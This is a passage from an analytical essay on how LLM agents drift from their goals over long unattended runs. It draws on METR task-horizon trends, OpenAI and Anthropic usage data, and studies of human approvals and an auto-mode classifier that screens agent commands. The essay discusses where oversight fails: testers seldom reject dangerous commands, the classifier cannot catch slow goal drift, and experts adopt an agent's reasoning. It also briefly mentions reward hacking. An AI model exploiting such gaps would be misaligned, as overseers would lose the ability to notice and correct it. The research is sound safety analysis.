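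Other drift was still continuing when measurement ended. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Judges scored the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns and was still falling at the end. It must level off eventually because the scale stops at zero, but by then the model would no longer be playing the character.

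Leins and colleagues suggest that the goal may keep coming up in customer-service conversations, whereas the friend's later messages never restated the student's character. They did not test this explanation, and they measured a different quantity from Dongre and colleagues.

Repeating the full character description three times slowed the later decline by 35%, and short reminders on the same schedule slowed it by 22%. Each correction stayed in the context for only one reply. Scores held roughly steady over four-turn intervals that included a correction and fell by about five points over those that didn't. Increasing the number of corrections from three to five helped only slightly. A monitoring model that identified which behaviours had changed and wrote specific instructions to fix them slowed the decline by 87%. For this kind of drift, the content of a correction seems to matter more than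 small changes in its timing.

### Damage that accumulates in the work

An agent's behaviour can stay the same while its errors accumulate in a file. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had models edit a document and then reverse the edit, so that a perfect model would restore the original. Each edit took place in a fresh session, with only the documents carried forward. Three of the strongest models lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 edits. When the experiment continued to 100 edits, losses slowed but did not stop, and GPT-5.4's score for preserving the document fell below 60%.

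The recurrence describes gradual change with limited noise, but these losses mostly came in sudden jumps. Drops of at least ten points in a single round trip accounted for about 80% of the damage. GPT-5.4 had such a drop in 13.9% of first round trips. If that risk had stayed constant, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth round trip, but only 55% did. The average risk did not rise as the runs went on, perhaps partly because the hardest documents failed early.

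*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes repeated exposure, where a longer run offers more opportunities for an error, from contamination, where an agent keeps and reuses a faulty result. Both can happen even when the agent's behaviour does not drift.

Sudden failures also make the spacing of checks matter, even when an agent's behaviour strongly tends to correct itself after drifting. If a failure is equally likely at any turn, it remains for about 50 turns on average with checks every 100 turns, but only about 5 with checks every 10. The agent may build on the damaged file throughout that time. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants were dissatisfied with confirming an agent's work only at the end. The study models the best schedule as a balance between the time each review takes and the expected effort of finding and redoing faulty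 work.

Coding agents show a similar build-up. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own programs to meet new requirements, without seeing the tests used to score them. The share of complexity in the most complicated functions rose in 77% of runs. Asking for better code made the first version cleaner but did not slow the decline in quality. In terms of the recurrence, the request lowered the starting value of *D* and left *g* unchanged.

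### What one number can hide

A single measure can stay flat while other behaviour changes. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), agents gave wrong or missing answers in 31% of their first ten tasks and 29% of later ones, but the share in which they checked their work fell from 83% to 68%. *SCARCE* (2026) found that teams of coding agents visibly changed their behaviour while their phrasing hardly changed.

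The restoring pull can also differ between kinds of drift. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of model instances in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* and found that toxicity converged more strongly than length. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes cases where the goal has disappeared from an agent's context from cases where the goal is present but the agent loses track of which object it refers to. The two cases need different repairs, and an operator could not tell from an average of them which repair to use.

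The choice of reference model is another limitation. GPT-4.1 and the model under test read the same conversation, so if its history misleads both in the same way, the measured divergence can stay low. A model better than GPT-4.1 could appear to drift because it answers differently. Even GPT-4.1's divergence from itself is uncertain, since Dongre and colleagues report it as below 0.05 in one place and estimate that it settles at 1.8 in another.

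Drift can also level off in a bad state. The simulated customers in τ-bench stayed within a narrow band of divergence, yet their average scores without reminders were below 3, the mark for "partially aligned". In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), models repeatedly turned text into images and back, and the 700 runs converged on just 12 visual motifs. Attractor states such as the endless goodbyes between Claude instances are also bounded. An agent stuck in such a loop could have a steady drift score while doing no useful work.

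## Task horizon and the forecasts built on it

The first premise is that agents can do ever longer tasks. The main evidence for it is METR's chart of task horizons, which has become a common starting point for forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

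### From human times to a horizon

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025. METR later enlarged the set of tasks but kept the method, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check.

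METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if two people succeed in four and nine hours, the task counts as six hours long, because √(4 × 9) = 6. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.

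An agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and the amount of text. METR flags runs that may involve reward hacking, and human reviewers check these and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the agent's probability of success for tasks of any length. With *t* as the human time, one way to write it is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>*β*</sup>),

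where *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *H*<sub>50</sub> the probability is one half, so *H*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon. The curve crosses 80% where (*t*/*H*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>*β*</sup> = 1/4, which gives

*H*<sub>80</sub> = *H*<sub>50</sub> / 4<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

Suppose *β* is 1, a value invented for illustration, and the 50% horizon is 27 hours. The 80% horizon is then 6.75 hours, and the 99% horizon is 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight might care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon.

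An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

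### Difficulty and running time

METR stresses that a horizon is "a measure of the difficulty of a task", not of how long an agent can act autonomously. When agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in a single pass where a person would revise it repeatedly.

This matters for chain drift because drift builds up over exchanges, not hours of human work. A better model may solve a harder task in fewer steps, giving it fewer chances to drift. A long run may also consist entirely of short tasks. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent that answers customer emails for a month may never attempt anything that would take a person an hour, so unattended running time has to be measured separately.

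The people whose work METR times also know little about the project beforehand. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor and thinks its times probably overstate how long the work would take an expert in their own job.

### The trend up to November 2026

| Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | About 7 months | METR |
| 2024 | 185 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| January–August 2025 | 135 days | ryan_greenblatt |
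| Latest trend, November 2026 | About 3.6 months (110 days) | Kinniment and colleagues |

The middle two estimates come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). The last comes from METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Those two points alone imply 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than METR's trend, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

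The choice of tasks affects the trend, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it enlarged its task set in January. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most human times in the November set are also estimates.

Estimates of individual models' horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. By March she considered this much too conservative because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable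 with the tasks it then had. The November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast, although it comes from a harder set of tasks.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), ErnestScribbler tested how much the trend depends on the measured times humans take to complete the tasks. METR treats the average time for each task as exact and ignores failed human attempts. When ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with these uncertainties included, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

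At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, though ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. If METR did so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for other tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

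### Extrapolating to November 2027

If the doubling time *d* stays constant, a horizon *H*<sub>0</sub> grows after *m* months to

*H*(*m*) = *H*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*m*/*d*</sup>.

With a doubling time of *d* = 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 3.33 times in twelve months, which multiplies it by 2<sup>3.33</sup>, or about 10. A horizon of 27 hours would therefore become about 270 hours by November 2027, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

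| Doubling time | Growth in a year | 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | About 270 hours |
| 4.2 months | 7.2 times | About 200 hours |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | About 90 hours |

The 270-hour forecast assumes a constant doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, made up a sizeable part of spending on computing power. METR's November figure corresponds to the same tenfold growth, so the slowdown had not yet begun. Estimates for successive periods show growth speeding up, and if that continues, 270 hours is too low.

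The extrapolation also assumes that difficulty keeps rising with human time in the same way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this relationship on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR's curve assumes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made some of the early growth in horizons easier to achieve. Further growth could become harder if tasks of several weeks require something that tasks of a day do not, such as remembering why an early decision was made.

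Testing the prediction directly would be expensive. If METR had two people attempt each of 50 tasks, and each attempt took 270 hours, the total would be 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. METR would probably have to estimate how long most of the tasks take people, so a horizon of 270 hours would be even less certain than one of 27 hours.

### Tasks that need judgement

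METR's November tests also included work that a program can't easily score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

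Models made some progress on the design task: METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. The ratings are some evidence that judgement is improving, but they don't show that it doubles every 3.6 months.

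One explanation for the gap is how models are trained. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can grade thousands of attempts quickly. A unit test can do this for code, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction is sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. It warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to verify.

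Even in programming, automatic checks can miss problems. In August 2025, METR (2025) reviewed 15 code changes written by an agent and found that none were ready to merge into the project. Changes that passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of human work on average. Models have become much better since then.

### Delegated research at OpenAI

On 18 November, OpenAI published new figures on the tasks its own researchers give to agents, in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

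The calculation below converts these rates into approximate horizons. It treats each task as if its length were the geometric midpoint of its band (2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer) and draws a curve of the type METR uses through the two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
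| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon for delegated research doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's trend, but it was only about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months. That estimate is shaky because it extrapolates the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands, but it suggests that OpenAI's agents improved more on hard tasks than in reliability on easy ones.

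The types of task also changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which jobs to delegate, which would raise the success rate even with the same model. They may also have delegated harder tasks within each band, which would lower the rate. The data can't separate these effects from improvements in the agents.

OpenAI's data are also skewed towards checkable work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

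Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Inference code can be tested too, so a checkable result doesn't guarantee success. Monitoring a training run is also very different from self-talk, because the agent receives a steady flow of new readings.

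### Naam's comparison with real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author Ramez Naam uses the OpenAI figures and similar data from Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do. He compares 80% horizons. Faisal reports his estimates for real work as about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the same as the rough calculation above.

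Naam compares these with horizons he reconstructs from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. For the same models, the reconstructed horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, exceed them by factors of 111 and 114. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the METR extrapolation predicts.

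His explanation is that benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. METR largely agrees. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The size of the gap and whether it will close are still in dispute.

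The first of Naam's three objections to his own argument is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. This objection partly weakens his largest ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which come from a reconstructed 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That reconstruction is probably too high, because METR's own figure for public models in November was 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon must be shorter than its 50% horizon. The ratios for matched models look more plausible, since 41 times nine minutes is about six hours, close to the 6.75 hours in the invented example above.

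Even if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, its lead couldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because these compare each company's models with a reconstruction for the same models. Such a lead would make the OpenAI and Google data a poor guide to the best agents, and Anthropic has not released comparable figures. It estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But it counts work as led by Claude when the model does most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is different from finishing a task alone.

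The last objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that has a different cause than the researcher thinks, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. METR removes flawed tasks from its set, but nobody does this for everyday requests. Impossible tasks particularly affect 80% horizons. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach it. Applying the 15% figure, which is invented, to the October data gives an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes on possible tasks, instead of 16. That roughly halves the gap, measured as a ratio, but most of it remains.

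The choice of success rate matters at least as much. At a 50% success rate, METR's figure is about 12 times the rough estimate for OpenAI's delegated work, and both have been growing quickly. If the ratio stayed at 12, delegated work would lag behind METR's tasks by 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months at the rate METR's figure doubles. If reliability keeps improving as slowly as the 80% figures suggest, the lag will be much longer for work that people can leave unchecked.

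### The AI Futures Project's forecast

On 10 November, before METR and OpenAI published these results, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

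Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, which METR had published five days earlier in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise emphasises the wide uncertainty, but takes the result as a reason to expect self-improving AI within about a year.

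If AI speeds up its own development, horizons could grow faster than a constant doubling time implies. But like the horizons themselves, an estimate based on clearly defined tasks would be a better guide to when agents can optimise training code than to when they can decide which research is worth doing.

### Checkable work and self-talk

The evidence supports the first premise for software and similar technical work, and OpenAI's figures suggest that the improvement carries over to real jobs, though at a lower level. Companies have a reason to use this improvement, and some users already do. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of Codex users had delegated work that would take a person more than eight hours.

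However, METR's tasks lack several of the self-talk conditions. The agent has a set task with a checkable result, and in a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix produces new information about what is still wrong. Growth in these horizons therefore can't show that agents could work equally long without such feedback. The evaluation-design task is closer to self-talk in that the agent gets no clear sign of whether its design is good, and the evidence of progress on it is much weaker.

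Longer horizons are mild evidence against the forecast. An agent that completes half of a set of 27-hour tasks must have stayed close enough to the goal in the successful runs to reach it. Horizons could hardly have grown this fast if harmful drift built up rapidly whenever an agent took on harder work. But the score records only the result, so it can't show whether the failed runs drifted or whether the successful ones changed in ways the tests didn't measure.

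A longer task may also have fewer useful checks along the way. An agent can compile a program thousands of times in a 270-hour project and still learn only at the end that it misunderstood what the user wanted. The test results would give it regular outside input and correct many small errors, but they wouldn't correct that misunderstanding. Drift in the agent's understanding of its goal could depend more on the time between checks by someone who knows the goal than on the length of the task.

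## How long agents run unattended and how often people step in

The second premise is that as agents become more capable, people leave them alone for longer and step in less often. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which covers millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with the API customers use to build their own agents. Only the Claude Code data include whole sessions. Anthropic can't reliably link API requests to one another, so it analysed individual tool calls in the API data.

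### The longest turns

In this study, a turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

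The median mostly reflects quick requests, many of them from new users. Long turns matter more for chain drift, because a 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median turns and gives the agent far more steps without a human message. Such turns are rare. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), so if long turns were spread evenly, about one session in 250 would include one. More likely, a few heavy users have them often and most people never do.

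This makes the percentile sensitive to who is using the product. Suppose heavy users account for 20% of turns, and only they have turns longer than 45 minutes, at a rate of one in 200. The 99.9th percentile is then 45 minutes. If the number of turns from everyone else doubles, only one turn in 1,800 is that long, and the percentile drops even though heavy users behave as before. Something like this may explain the fall after mid-January, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from the holidays with more tightly defined work.

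The rise before January was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements contributed along with better models. That seems right, although the rise could also be smooth because users adopt new models gradually.

The turn-length data are almost a year old and cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic's later report also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Neither dataset would include an agent started by a script at midnight, which is a clear case of unattended running.

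### One task in hours, minutes and model calls

When Anthropic published the study, METR put the 50% task horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn then lasted about 42 minutes, a seventh of that. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, while turn length measures how long the agent runs, so users were not necessarily allowing agents only a seventh of the autonomy they could handle.

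An invented task shows the difference. A skilled person would need five hours to replace an outdated payment library in a program. An agent does it with 120 tool calls and a closing message, which makes 121 model calls. If each model call takes 12 seconds and each command takes 6 seconds to run, the job takes

121 × 12 + 120 × 6 = 2,172 seconds, or about 36 minutes.

| | Human time | Agent running time | Longest turn | Model calls |
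|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works straight through | 5 hours | 36 minutes | 36 minutes | 121 |
| Model writes 2.5 times as fast | 5 hours | 22 minutes | 22 minutes | 121 |
| Agent asks one question halfway | 5 hours | 36 minutes | 18 minutes | 122 |

The middle row uses the speed-up that Anthropic's Fast Mode gives Claude Opus 4.6. It shortens the turn by 14 minutes, but the agent is just as autonomous and drift could build up over the same number of steps. The question halfway through cuts the longest turn in half, which does matter for drift because the agent gets input from a person.

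The number of steps between two human messages is therefore a better guide to drift than the number of minutes. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, each prompt in Claude Code led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and about eight when the user kept control of how to carry out the work. Most of these actions, such as reading a file or running a command, return results to the agent, so a typical coding session is very different from self-talk.

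### The gap between ability and use

Turn lengths can't be compared with METR's horizon, so the better evidence for Anthropic's "deployment overhang" of unused autonomy comes from its own staff. Anthropic found that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

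This is good evidence that autonomy increased at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of unused capacity for autonomy, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and so needs less correction. Sessions also vary in how much work they cover. If employees had started splitting large jobs into more sessions, interventions per session would have fallen even if they supervised just as closely.

In April 2026 Anthropic said it had given Claude Mythos Preview more ways to act, with less frequent human interaction. This is consistent with the earlier fall in interventions. At about the same time, OpenAI's researchers were still stepping in regularly on their agents' longer tasks.

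### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could choose to approve everything automatically instead. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

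These figures compare users at different levels of experience rather than following the same users over time. They include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to turn off the prompts from the start.

Experienced users interrupt more often per turn, but they may interrupt less often per action. Anthropic's June report rated how well users knew the subject of each session, and found about five actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts. If new users resemble the novices and experienced users resemble the experts, interruptions fall from one per 100 actions to one per 133 as users gain experience. The match is rough, because someone with 750 sessions can still be a novice at a given task, but it casts doubt on the idea that experienced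 users supervise each step more closely.

Claude also stops itself. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic lists the most common reasons for both kinds of stop:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
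| To gather diagnostics or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A third of Claude's stops were to get test results, diagnostics or access. Better tools and wider permissions could remove many of these stops without changing the model's judgement, but people would then have fewer occasions to look at the work. Questions about which approach to take or what a vague request means are more useful against drift because they bring the user's intentions back into the context. However, the agent has to notice that it is unsure before it asks, and an agent whose understanding of the goal has slowly shifted may be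 too confident to do so.

In the API data, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes counted human messages that the agent was only processing, such as comments it had to moderate. Counts of human messages in coding logs can also be too high. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) notes that when Claude Code starts further sessions of itself, the instructions it writes may look just like something a user typed, although a check of 100 messages from one advanced user found no obvious errors.

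### A classifier takes over the approvals

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August, the share had risen to 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A test with 1,053 paid testers suggests that many people don't read approval prompts. A high approval rate alone wouldn't show this, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore had one prompt in each session replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose,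 so developers protecting their own code might do better. But the low stakes don't explain the decline within a session as well, and that decline is a concern for long runs, where the person approving commands would have to catch problems that appear late.

Users treat plans quite differently. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject 39% of them. A yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability *p* carries on average

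*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits of information. This comes to 0.19 bits for a permission prompt (*p* = 0.97) and 0.96 bits for a plan (*p* = 0.61), so one answer about a plan tells the agent about as much as five answers about commands. It also concerns the direction of the work, which is where drift in the agent's understanding of the goal would show.

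On 14 August, Anthropic began to make auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If Claude Code is making no progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it can go back to asking the user for permission. By early December, recent versions started interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

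The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. It looks clearly better than a tired user at preventing a database from being deleted. But it is not designed to notice when an agent has spent two hours improving the wrong part of a program with safe commands. The classifier is also a model, so its decisions, unlike a user's refusal, don't count as outside input.

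Auto mode also makes longer runs practical. Anthropic reports that Nuro uses it for research agents that work overnight to raise scores on evaluation metrics and have code changes ready for review by morning. Nobody steps in for hours, but the agents have a task, a measurable result and a human reviewer at the end.

### Several agents for each person

Agents also run unattended more when one person starts several at once. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its coding agents often run in concurrent sessions, and that a growing number of its researchers have four or more running at once at some point in the day, including sub-agents. Before June, the total running time of agents in its research organisation was below the total for human labour. By mid-August, it was about three times the human total.

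OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) shows that the heaviest individual users are well beyond that. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar change among Anthropic's staff, using interactive sessions. The last column of the table is the calculated time a person could spend watching each hour of agent work if they did nothing else in an eight-hour day.

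| Group | Agent time | Date | Attention available per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research organisation | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Mid-August 2026 | 19 minutes |
| Anthropic employees | 6 agent hours per employee hour | August 2026 | 10 minutes |
| OpenAI users at the 99th percentile | More than 60 hours a day | June 2026 | Less than 8 minutes |

Running more agents in parallel does not make any one chain longer. Sixty hours could consist of hundreds of short jobs, each with little opportunity to drift. But each job still gets less human attention, and reading everything afterwards does not solve this. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes reading times from the study of Anthropic's staff. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 12 hours to read a week of agent output in marketing and communications, and 424 hours in engineering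 and research. An engineer who read for a full 40-hour week would get through about 9% of the engineering and research output.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic waiting for human input. An agent writes nothing while it waits, so it can't drift during that time. A shortage of people free to answer now seems to limit agents at Anthropic more than a lack of permission does.

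That gives companies a reason to make agents ask fewer questions, or to let other agents handle them. Managing agents already took up 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, up from 10%. Hochstein mentions one agent that sorts other agents' requests. If such agents also begin to answer the requests, waiting time and human input will both fall.

### What fewer approvals mean for correcting drift

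The fall in approvals could mean that people no longer correct agents during a run. Only tests, tool results and the model's own tendencies would then limit drift, though a reviewer could still reject the work afterwards. Longer runs would directly increase the risk of drift unless something other than a person corrected the agent's behaviour.

Anthropic favours another interpretation, that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the agent and interrupt when something goes wrong. This could correct drift better than approvals did. Chain drift consists of small changes, so an attentive user could approve a hundred sensible commands without noticing that the work had changed direction. A user who occasionally compares the work with the goal is more likely to notice. Monitoring still works best on sudden failures, because during a slow change there is no obvious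 moment to step in.

For interactive coding up to early 2026, the evidence fits Anthropic's interpretation better. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, sent a new message about every ten actions and interrupted more as they gained experience. But only about a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections. If that share holds for experienced users, who interrupted 9% of turns, they supplied context or corrections this way in about 3% of turns. Most steering probably happens in the user's next message, and these messages become rarer as each one sets off more work.

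The figures from the summer and autumn are less reassuring, since a person running several agents can't watch them all. Software is also an easy case, as Anthropic acknowledges, because people can test and compare code before they release it. In fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, users may be slower to hand over control, but once they do, they are less likely to notice drift.

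People who do watch an agent may not correct it either. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, which was picked by a coin flip without the participants' knowledge. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

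The trial suggests that a person who has worked beside an agent all day may have adopted some of its assumptions. If the agent has drifted from the goal, a colleague who sees only the original request and the finished work could be the better judge. Both options in the trial were reasonable, though, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that experts would miss an obvious departure from the goal.

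## Agents that persist, set their own tasks and work in teams

The third premise is that model-written text and self-chosen work fill the time between human inputs. Most agents sold as "always-on" don't run day and night, and what they read when they do run varies greatly between designs. An agent that did run constantly without a user would seem to be the clearest case, since it would soon have little to read except its own output.

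### Always-on agents that mostly sleep

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (November 2026), a guide for developers, describes persistent agents that are idle most of the time, with nothing calling the model. When an event starts a run, the harness opens a session (the transcript of messages and tool calls), and the agent works in the usual loop until it finishes the task. It then saves information about what happened and becomes idle again.

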